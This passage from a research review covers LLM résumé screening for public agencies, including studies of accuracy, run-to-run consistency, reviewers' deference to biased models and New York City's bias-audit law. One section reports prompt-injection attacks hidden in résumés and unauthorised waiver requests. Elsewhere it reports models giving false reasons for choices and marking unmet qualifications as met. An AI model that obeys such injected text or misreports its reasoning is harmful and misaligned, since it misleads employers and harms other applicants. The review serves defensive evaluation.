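Match Score had an advantage on this test because Eightfold had trained it on recruiters' decisions in earlier hiring data, while the LLMs received only a prompt. The candidates also came from Eightfold's own audit data. The paper does not report whether recruiters saw the Match Score before deciding whom to interview. If they did, some of the agreement between the score and their decisions reflects the score's influence on them. Match Score's lead nearly disappeared when the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail at each model's median. Match Score then had an F1 of 0.753 and GPT-4.1 had 0.749. F1 combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates the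 model selected.

The impact ratios favour Match Score more clearly, but GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 depends on which groups are compared. It is the pass rate for Native American candidates (59.3%) divided by the rate for Asian candidates (76.6%). The rates for Black and White candidates were 65.9% and 68.5%, a ratio of 0.96. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias inherent in the LLMs, but real applicants from different groups may also differ in their qualifications. Match Score and GPT-4o each passed more than 60% of candidates overall, so these ratios are weak evidence of what would happen at an agency that selects the top 10%.

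### Résumés with a known order of merit

Castleman and colleagues built résumé pairs in which one candidate was known to be stronger, so they did not have to rely on recruiters. They used 186 current job descriptions and had nine models either pick the stronger candidate or abstain.

When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 were right at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% or 93% of pairs, depending on which LLM had written the résumés, GPT-5 in 83% or 90%, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% or 59%. The one-qualification test is more useful to an agency, because many applicants near a pass mark probably differ by about that much.

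For most models, over 80% of the errors were abstentions, in which the model missed the difference between the candidates, rather than choices of the weaker candidate. The exception was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. An agency can send abstentions to an official, but if its software forbids ties, the model has to choose, and some of those choices will be wrong.

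Accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points when the researchers repeated the test with anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum. They also found that the models' outputs sometimes correctly described two candidates as equally qualified, then gave a false reason for choosing one, such as "better formatting".

This method tests only easy comparisons, because each pair is built so that the better candidate has every qualification the other has. Officials often have to weigh different strengths, such as five years of casework against a relevant degree, and the experiment includes no pairs of that kind.

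### The November 2026 audit

*Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026) used the same approach to compare six output formats on four open-weight models, with 14 job descriptions from India. Experts who checked the intended order of the résumés agreed with it in about 80% of their judgements, so the order treated as correct was open to some dispute.

Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications. When the researchers removed three required qualifications, the average score fell in at least 93% of jobs for every model. Yes-or-no decisions were much less sensitive. After the same change, DeepSeek-V4-Pro shortlisted the candidate less often in 86% of jobs, but Nemotron-3-Ultra in only 14%.

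For a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three of the required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones. MiniMax still shortlisted all three versions every time. A public agency that used its yes-or-no shortlisting answers to check minimum qualifications would advance people who don't meet them.

A model can be given a checklist and asked to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models tested reliably noticed added qualifications, but when the researchers removed required evidence, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek to 26% for MiniMax. An agency should therefore test a checklist on résumés with known omissions before relying on it.

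The same score could also go with a yes from one model and a no from another. The researchers found the pass mark that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and these ranged from 53 to 73, so an agency that changes models has to set its pass mark again.

In direct comparisons, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time when it came first. Most of the models Rozado tested favoured the first position instead, so an auditor can't assume which position a new model will favour.

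### Scores that change from run to run

A score cannot predict job performance well if it changes when the model reads the same file again. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) collected 4,600 ratings of interview answers from nine frontier models and found poor consistency between repeated runs. The models also made little use of the five-point scale, and their ratings varied about as much as if it had only two equally common values. Under the rule of many, which needs a full ranking, ties and noise would determine most of the order among applicants with such scores.

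Standard test theory gives the cost of this inconsistency. Call the correlation between two runs on the same applicants the reliability. If a perfectly consistent version of the score would have a correlation of 0.4 with performance, and the reliability is 0.5, a single run achieves

0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28.

Averaging four runs raises the reliability to (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8, and the correlation to about 0.36. Rubin and Grissom therefore treat the number of runs as a design choice. However, averaging reduces only random error, so it won't help if the model misreads a certain licence every time.

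Asking several models may not catch such mistakes, because agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 190 pairs of models that rated how well résumés fitted jobs. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65, and the correlation was higher when both models were more accurate. Some of this correlation may come from measuring error against human ratings, since every accurate model would seem to make the same mistake where the human rater was wrong.

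Consistent decisions don't show that a screening method predicts job performance. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* reports that two simple keyword-matching methods reversed only 4% and 5% of their decisions when résumés were reworded, far fewer than the LLMs did, but it warns against concluding that keyword matching is the better way to screen people.

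### Applications written with AI

Many applicants now write their applications with the same models that employers use to evaluate them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés from before the spread of LLMs and had several models write a new opening summary for each. A model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

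After the researchers adjusted for measures of writing quality, the larger models still favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o's 82-point gap means that it chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In a simulation, candidates who had used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced the self-preference gap from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. Combining GPT-4o with two very small models in a majority vote reduced its gap to 30. Two of the three votes then come from models that may be poor at judging candidates, so an agency would need to check accuracy as well as self-preference.

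The effect is much smaller when everyone uses AI and the evaluator sees the whole application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of CVs and jobs, and nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, they scored the most favoured model's letters 0.45 points above their average for the same candidate, and the least favoured model's 0.53 points below. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points. Some models also favoured their own letters more than others did. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own.

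Small differences can still make people lose a place. The researchers divided the 50 candidates for each job into a stronger and a weaker half. When the stronger half used Llama 3.1 8B, which runs free on a laptop, and the weaker half used DeepSeek V3.2, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of the writing tool, in addition to the roughly two who lost them when everyone used the same tool.

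A letter's resemblance to the job advertisement best explained its score, and mattered nearly three times as much as any other feature of the writing. An applicant can increase that resemblance by pasting the advertisement into a chatbot, without gaining any skill. An agency could avoid much of the problem by scoring verifiable experience instead of cover letters and personal summaries.

AI writing can also make applications less informative for everyone. Pagan and colleagues cite an analysis of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that written applications had become "cheap talk" and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often. A score that predicted performance well in 2022, when good letters took effort, may do worse now, so validity evidence can become outdated even if the agency never changes its model.

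### Hidden text and unauthorised requests

Some applicants put text in a résumé that software can read but people can't see, such as white letters on a white page. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for such text. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the researchers and uses their detection methods. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening. At that rate, about 14 of the 1,400 applications in the earlier example would contain it.

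More than 90% of the hidden passages listed extra skills or invented experience and contained no instructions. A model that correctly ignores commands in a résumé may therefore still count a hidden list of skills as evidence. One of the researchers' detectors compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from the page, and flags anything that appears only in the extracted text.

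Explicit instructions are less common but can work. *Can AI Judge You?* tested three kinds: an order to shortlist the candidate, a false claim that an official had waived a requirement, and a request to accept related experience as sufficient. Without protection, three of the four models often followed them. Warning the model that the résumé was untrusted and placing a marker between all its words sharply reduced compliance in MiniMax and DeepSeek. GPT-OSS-120B resisted with the warning alone, but Nemotron kept complying even with the marker. An agency therefore has to test the defence on the model it will use.

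The same audit tested requests from inside the organisation. The models complied 65% of the time when a user without authority asked them to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. Stating the permission rules in the prompt cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text as well cut it to about 1%. Even one such waiver is a violation in a merit system, so the software itself should block unauthorised changes instead of leaving the decision to the model, as the researchers also advise.

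In all 93 cases where an attack reversed the decision, the model's justification also contained new errors or contradictions. For example, one model changed an unmet qualification to "met" and gave a reason. An official would have a good chance of catching the problem by comparing the explanation with the résumé, but might miss it by reading the explanation alone.

### What a valid score is worth

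None of these experiments followed applicants into a job. The closest evidence concerns purpose-built systems that score recorded interviews. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports an average correlation of 0.24 between their scores and work outcomes across five organisations. An agency can't assume that a general-purpose model with a prompt written in-house would do as well.

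A correlation of 0.24 sounds poor, but even a weak predictor can be useful when an agency chooses a few people from many. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of applicants score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is that figure multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain over hiring at random is

1.755 × 0.2 ≈ 0.35 standard deviations of performance,

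and with a correlation of 0.4 it is twice that, about 0.70.

A screening model's validity can be compared with published figures for other hiring methods. In a 2022 re-analysis of earlier research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated an average validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same job-related questions, and 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do part of the job. An influential 1998 review had reported 0.51 and 0.54. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often overcorrected for the narrow range of scores among people hired.

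| Correlation with performance | Gain from hiring the top 10% | Share of hires who would beat the median applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 0.33 (work samples) | 0.58 | 73% |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 77% |
| 0.42 (structured interviews) | 0.74 | 79% |

The 0.24 for video interviews is not directly comparable with the published averages, which include corrections for unreliable performance ratings. If the ratings behind the 0.24 had a reliability of 0.6, the corrected figure would be 0.24 / √0.6, or about 0.31.

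The gain also depends on how selective the agency is. If it hires half of its applicants, a correlation of 0.2 yields a gain of only 0.16 standard deviations.

An agency is more likely to use a résumé score to decide whom to interview than to make the final choice. Suppose it rejects the lower-scoring half of applicants, using a score that has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance. By the same arithmetic, it turns away about 36% of the people who would have been in the top tenth of performers, and even a good structured interview can't identify them later because they never reach it. With a correlation of 0.4, the figure is about 23%.

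## Experiments with human reviewers and live hiring

Many employers rely on a person to catch a screening model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 report by the careers website Resume Builder that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. This safeguard works only if reviewers disagree with the model when it is wrong. In controlled experiments, reviewers often went along with a biased model, although recruiters at a Danish job portal partly corrected one.

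### Reviewers given biased recommendations

Wilson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, recruited US adults through an online research panel and analysed the choices of 528 of them. About 39% had a little experience hiring or managing people. The study covered 16 occupations, eight well paid (such as nurse practitioner and construction manager) and eight low paid (such as housekeeper and usher).

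In each task, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants who didn't pick him therefore had to choose two candidates from one racial group and only one from the other.

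Participants did the task once without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The researchers simulated the recommendations, so they knew exactly how biased the recommendations were. With moderate bias, the simulated AI copied or reversed the racial preferences of three embedding models, and with severe bias, it recommended candidates from only one group. The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured the White candidates.

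| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

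Under moderate bias, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. Under severe bias, they resisted a little but still followed the AI 85% to 91% of the time. Distrusting the AI gave limited protection, since for high-status jobs, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when it recommended no White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

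Participants who took an implicit association test before screening chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links race with social status. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the analysis did not show that the test made people follow the AI less, so the result is weak support for relying on bias training.

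The task also made it easy to defer to the AI. Four candidates were about equally good, and the AI never recommended the unqualified one, so following it never meant choosing a weaker person. The results show that people let a biased model break ties, which matters when many applicants are close to the pass mark, but they don't show whether an official would accept an obviously wrong rejection. The researchers also discarded 345 of 2,300 tasks because careless participants had picked the unqualified candidate.

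Professionals with money at stake also followed a biased model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In the hiring version, participants saw pairs of real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task, hired one from each pair, and earned more if that person had done well. Some participants had no AI, while others saw advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

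Participants were equally likely to follow either model, even though the researchers had warned the generic model's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

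### Recruiters who partly corrected a model

The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs there between 2023 and 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each job, a matching model recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could use that list or search the CV database instead. The system hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

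Among everyone with an available CV, the researchers divided the share of women whom recruiters contacted by the share of men. For jobs where recruiters consulted the list, contacting the model's top candidates automatically would have produced a ratio of 0.710. The candidates whom recruiters chose from the list had a ratio of 0.791, and adding those they found through their own searches raised it to 0.854. When recruiters didn't consult the list, the ratio was 0.813.

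The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is the most convincing result, because it compares the model and the recruiters on the same jobs. Recruiters decided when to use the list, so the gap between 0.854 and 0.813 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The ratio doesn't account for qualifications, and the data end when a recruiter contacts a candidate, so a higher ratio doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better people.

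These recruiters had more freedom than the participants in the American experiment. They viewed about 106 CVs for each job, contacted about 23 people, and could look beyond the model's list. An agency that shows officials only the model's top ten applicants gives them much less chance to correct the model.

A better model may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. An agency should therefore test its reviewers again after upgrading a model, even if the new one makes fewer mistakes.

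### AI interviews for call-centre jobs

In the largest live trial, the AI conducted interviews but did not recommend whom to hire. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the trial, run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the 67,056 eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

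Human recruiters made every hiring decision. They reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a standardised language and analytical test, and they knew whether a person or the AI had asked the questions.

| Share of all assigned applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
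| Were still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Retention was higher because more people started work; starters in both groups were equally likely to stay. After a month, 626 of the 763 starters in the human-interview group (82.0%) remained, compared with 2,172 of 2,653 in the AI group (81.9%). The revised version, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), also found no decline in the productivity of those hired.

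The AI covered 6.8 topics on average, compared with 5.5 for human interviewers, which may have given recruiters more useful information. Recruiters rated the AI's interviews slightly higher, but in their decisions they relied less on those ratings and more on the language test. Some of the extra offers may also have come from separating the interviewer from the evaluator, which an agency could do without AI. Recruiters evaluated their own interviews, whereas the AI's were evaluated by someone who had not spoken to the applicant.

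The AI did not speed up hiring overall. Among applicants whom the firm interviewed remotely and hired, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days with AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer, because recruiters took longer to review the AI's interviews. About 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG.

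Civil-service hiring differs from PSG's in ways that limit what an agency can conclude from this trial. PSG had steady demand for staff and could make an offer to anyone above its quality bar. An agency with ten vacancies has to rank its applicants, so better interviews might change who gets the jobs but could not produce 12% more hires. The call-centre jobs paid roughly $280 to $435 a month in an industry with very high turnover, where staying for a month counts as success. One-month retention is weak evidence of whether a benefits examiner will make sound decisions three years later. An agency must also apply veterans' preference and show that its questions relate to the job. Jabarian cautions, in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best. A government call centre fits that description better than most public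 jobs do.

### Live trials in technical hiring

In the call-centre trial, recruiters knew who had conducted each interview. In *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), the final interviewer did not know which applicants the AI had helped to select. Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1, which makes the interview system.

Their first experiment covered 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs who had all completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided the applicants between recruiters who saw the AI's report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword score. A hiring manager then interviewed the candidates on both shortlists. Of the candidates shortlisted with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The gap of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1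 to 34 points.

The second experiment randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior engineering job to a process with or without an AI interview. The pass rate was 20 points higher with the AI interview, but each group had only 35 finalists, and the difference could be due to chance.

The recruiters' behaviour in that experiment is more informative about oversight. About 75% of the applicants whom the company invited to an AI interview never completed it. Recruiters could still shortlist these applicants but did not consider them, so the interview, an optional source of information, in effect screened them out. Recruiters also seldom opened the interview video or transcript to check the AI's report. An agency using such a system should include everyone it invited when calculating selection rates, or it will miss any gap that the interview requirement creates.

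In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for three US technology jobs to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. Compared with no interview, the recorded format reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and the live format reduced it by 17. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview.

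Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored 1,019 recorded interviews. Shortlists based on the AI scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more candidates from under-represented racial minorities than those based on the recruiters' scores. The AI scores were also at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. Recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how recruiters scored the rest. Human judgement is therefore a doubtful standard for deciding when the AI is wrong. However, employment and seniority don't measure performance in a particular job. Most Fortune 100 companies also use this AI tool, so some later employers may have relied on similar scores.

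### Known bias or real outcomes

Wilson and colleagues set the AI's bias themselves, so they could measure deference by comparing people's choices with and without it. But their participants made no real hires and had little to lose from a bad choice. Jabarian and Henkel observed real offers and departures, but their recruiters had no AI hiring recommendation to defer to, so the trial cannot show whether recruiters would have corrected a biased one. Even in live trials where the AI rates applicants, researchers seldom know which ratings are wrong.

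An agency could use both methods. It can plant known errors in the model's recommendations on past applications and count how many its officials correct. It can also randomly show or hide the model's assessment of current applications, as Aka and colleagues did, and follow the people it hires. It should not plant errors in recommendations on current applications, because a real applicant could lose a job.

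### What makes a review independent

An official who sees the model's score first may look for reasons to agree with it. The simplest remedy is for the official to read the file, use the crediting plan to reach and record a decision, and then see the score. The agency should keep both the initial and the final decision. If officials often change their decisions when the score disagrees with them, but seldom when it agrees, the score is clearly influencing them. These records also help show whether a decision rests on the official's own review, which matters under the federal principal-basis test.

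Reading every file this way would use up much of the time the model saves. At five minutes each, the 1,400 applications in the earlier example would take about 117 hours. An agency could instead use blind review for a random sample and for applicants near the pass mark.

The sample must include applicants the model rejected. In that example the model advanced 390 applicants and rejected 1,010, and an official who reads only the referral list will never find a qualified person who was rejected. If officials check 100 random rejections and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or some 30 wrongly rejected applicants. The agency should mix the files of rejected and advanced applicants so that reviewers can't guess the model's decision.

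Reviewers should also record a reason that cites evidence in the application, such as the dates of required work experience. "Agree with score" doesn't show that anyone read the file. A specific reason is better evidence, but reviewers who have seen the model's score can still write one to justify it, so reasons are most useful when reviewers record them before seeing the score.

Human review takes time and reviewers make mistakes, so an agency should test their work too. It can compare its reviewers' decisions with those of officials who never see the model's score, and measure how long reviewers take, how many errors they correct and how serious the remaining errors are. Reviewers also need enough time and information, and the authority to reject the model's recommendation. The European professionals asked for guidance, so an agency should probably write down when officials may override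 the model and make clear that they won't be penalized for doing so.

### Why a low overturn rate is ambiguous

The easiest measure of oversight is the overturn rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers reverse. A low rate may mean that the model is usually right or that reviewers usually defer to it. Suppose officials review 1,000 recommendations and reverse 50 of them, a rate of 5%. Very different situations could produce that figure:

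| Situation | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor model, deferential reviewers | 250 | 50 | 0 | 200 |
| Accurate model, poor reviewers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

In general, if *e* is the share of the model's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reverse, then

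overturn rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

One number cannot show all three. A high rate is not reassuring by itself either, since the managers in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study who made more exceptions to a hiring test hired people who left sooner.

Planted errors give an estimate of *c*. If reviewers catch 30 of 40 planted errors, the estimate is 75%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points. Files that the model judged correctly give an estimate of *f*. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, such as an overlooked licence or a misread employment date, because reviewers who catch absurd mistakes may still miss most of the errors that keep applicants from getting a job.

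## Published bias audits under New York City's law

Employers can keep the results of all the tests described so far private, but New York City requires those that screen applicants with certain automated tools to publish some figures. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a yearly bias audit of each tool, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The audits are a rare public source of selection rates from real hiring, but they omit a lot, and many employers have published nothing.

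### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement. Under DCWP's 2023 rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces that judgement if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

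The law clearly covers a screening model that rejects applicants by itself, but not one whose score counts the same as a written test. It probably also excludes a model that only writes a prose summary of each résumé, although such summaries can be biased too. The employer decides for itself how much weight the output carries. Reviewers often follow a biased model, as they did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, so an employer could sincerely but wrongly believe that its reviewers make the decisions.

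Before using a covered tool, an employer must:

- have an independent auditor complete a bias audit no more than a year earlier;
- post a summary of the results on its website, with the date it began using the tool;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

An auditor is not independent if it helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial stake in either. DCWP does not approve auditors. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

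The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe at most $500 + 29 × $1,500 = $44,000, plus any penalties for missing notices.

The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance on the law, confirms that employers need not take any specific action after an audit, whatever the impact ratios are. Discrimination law still applies, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

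### Selection rates and scoring rates

If a tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates a scoring rate instead:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / all people in the group.

The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. Including the combinations is a strength of the law, because results by race alone can hide a penalty that falls only on Black men, as An and colleagues' experiment showed.

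The scoring rate is less useful, because few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose two equally large groups have normally distributed scores, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations below group A's. About 54% of A and 46% of B score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.85. If the agency advances only the top 10% to interviews, it takes 11.74% of A and 8.26% of B, a ratio of 0.70. With the same scores, the published ratio would be above four-fifths and the ratio of interview rates would be below it.

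Another problem is that small groups can produce low ratios by chance, as the rule's own example illustrates. An employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor divides them into 14 combinations of race and sex. The lowest ratio is 0.33, for Asian women, because 3 of 12 scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. If the 14 groups had 12 people each and the tool treated everyone alike, chance would typically produce a highest rate of about 75% and a lowest of about 25%, which gives about the same ratio.

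An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the example, the two smallest groups have four people each, or 2.4%, so they stay in. Moving one person in either group across the median changes that group's rate by 25 percentage points. The rule does not require the auditor to report whether any gap could be due to chance.

### What the audit leaves out

The law does not require evidence that a tool's scores relate to the job, so a tool that barely distinguishes between applicants could get excellent audit results.

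The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Employers do not have to test for bias related to disability, pregnancy or age (the basis of the collective action in *Mobley v. Workday*). Groves and colleagues analyzed the public comments on the law and concluded that industry lobbying helped keep it that narrow.

An annual audit suits software that changes slowly. Changing a language model's prompt can alter its bias considerably, so the system in use may behave quite differently from the one audited ten months ago. The law is unclear about when a new prompt makes an audited tool count as a new one.

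### Whether the law reaches public employers

The law applies to "an employer or an employment agency". It does not define "employer" or mention public agencies, and DCWP's guidance does not mention them either. The text therefore neither exempts a city agency nor clearly covers one.

Some evidence suggests that the Council had private employers in mind. It took the audit's race and sex categories from the EEO-1, the federal form for companies, whereas state and local governments have used the EEO-4. Mayuga (2025), who then headed DCWP, told the Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the law applies broadly to "individuals and businesses across the city". *NYC Local Law 144*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classifies the law as applying primarily to the private sector. A court could still read "employer" in its ordinary sense, which includes a city department.

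Enforcing the law against a city agency would be awkward because DCWP would have to seek penalties from another part of its own government. If the dispute went to court, the law assigns the case to the corporation counsel, the city's own lawyer. State and federal agencies with offices in New York have a stronger claim to be exempt than city agencies do, since a city generally cannot regulate the governments above it without their consent.

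City agencies report their algorithmic tools each year under a separate measure, Local Law 35. A city spokesperson quoted in City & State (2026) said the March 2026 report listed a record number of tools. The system relies on agencies to report their own tools, and a list of tools cannot replace selection rates.

An applicant for a city job may not find a bias audit. A public agency that buys a product also used by private employers in New York can ask the vendor for the published audit, but the figures will cover other employers' applicants.

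### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits when each tool and type of job is counted separately. The search took hundreds of hours, because DCWP apparently keeps no public collection and some employers replaced one year's audit with the next at the same web address. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union. The team published its data and code so others can check the results.

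In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An audit with 14 small groups will often contain a low ratio by chance, so this figure does not mean that half of the tools are biased. Counting the results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. In 41% of the low results, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

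Many audits also contained errors or omissions:

| Problem | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |

The formula divides by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Ratios above 1 usually appeared because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

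An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool, but the rule sets no minimum contribution. The employers may also have hired for different jobs and used different pass marks.

Pooling data from several employers can easily hide a problem at one of them. Suppose ten employers each receive 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Nine of them advance 30% of both groups, and the tenth advances 30% of A but only 15% of B. The tenth employer's ratio is 0.5. In the pooled data, 30% of A and 28.5% of B advance, a ratio of 0.95, and all ten employers may post that figure.

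The researchers found that audits of tools from HireVue, an interview software company, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The rule permits this, but readers could seldom tell how much of the data came from an employer's own hiring.

If an employer has too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined that phrase or said what counts as adequate test data. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real data, and the source of the rest was unclear. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate, so neither audit's figures provide any information about the tool.

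Auditors could use better test data. They could run an agency's past applications through the current model and prompt, or submit matched applications, and describe the method in the summary. The rule allows this but does not require it.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants usually don't have to state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves out anyone who hasn't stated them. Several of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected left out far more people for this reason than they included.

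Suppose 1,200 people apply for a job. The agency advances 180 of the 600 applicants in group A (30%) and 100 of the 400 in group B (25%), so it reports an impact ratio of 0.83. It also advances 40 of the 200 applicants whose group it doesn't know. The true ratio depends on how many of those 40, and of the other 160, belong to each group.

| Who the 200 unknown applicants are | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Impact ratio |
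|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 30.0% | 25.0% | 0.83 |
| 100 in each group, with 20 advancing from each | 28.6% | 24.0% | 0.84 |
| 100 in each group, with all 40 who advance in A | 31.4% | 20.0% | 0.64 |
| 100 in each group, with all 40 who advance in B | 25.7% | 28.0% | 0.92 (A is lower) |
| The 40 who advance all in A, the 160 others all in B | 34.4% | 17.9% | 0.52 |

The last row is the worst case for group B and is very unlikely. If the unknown applicants resemble the others, the published ratio is about right. But they may differ, for example if applicants who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the question blank.

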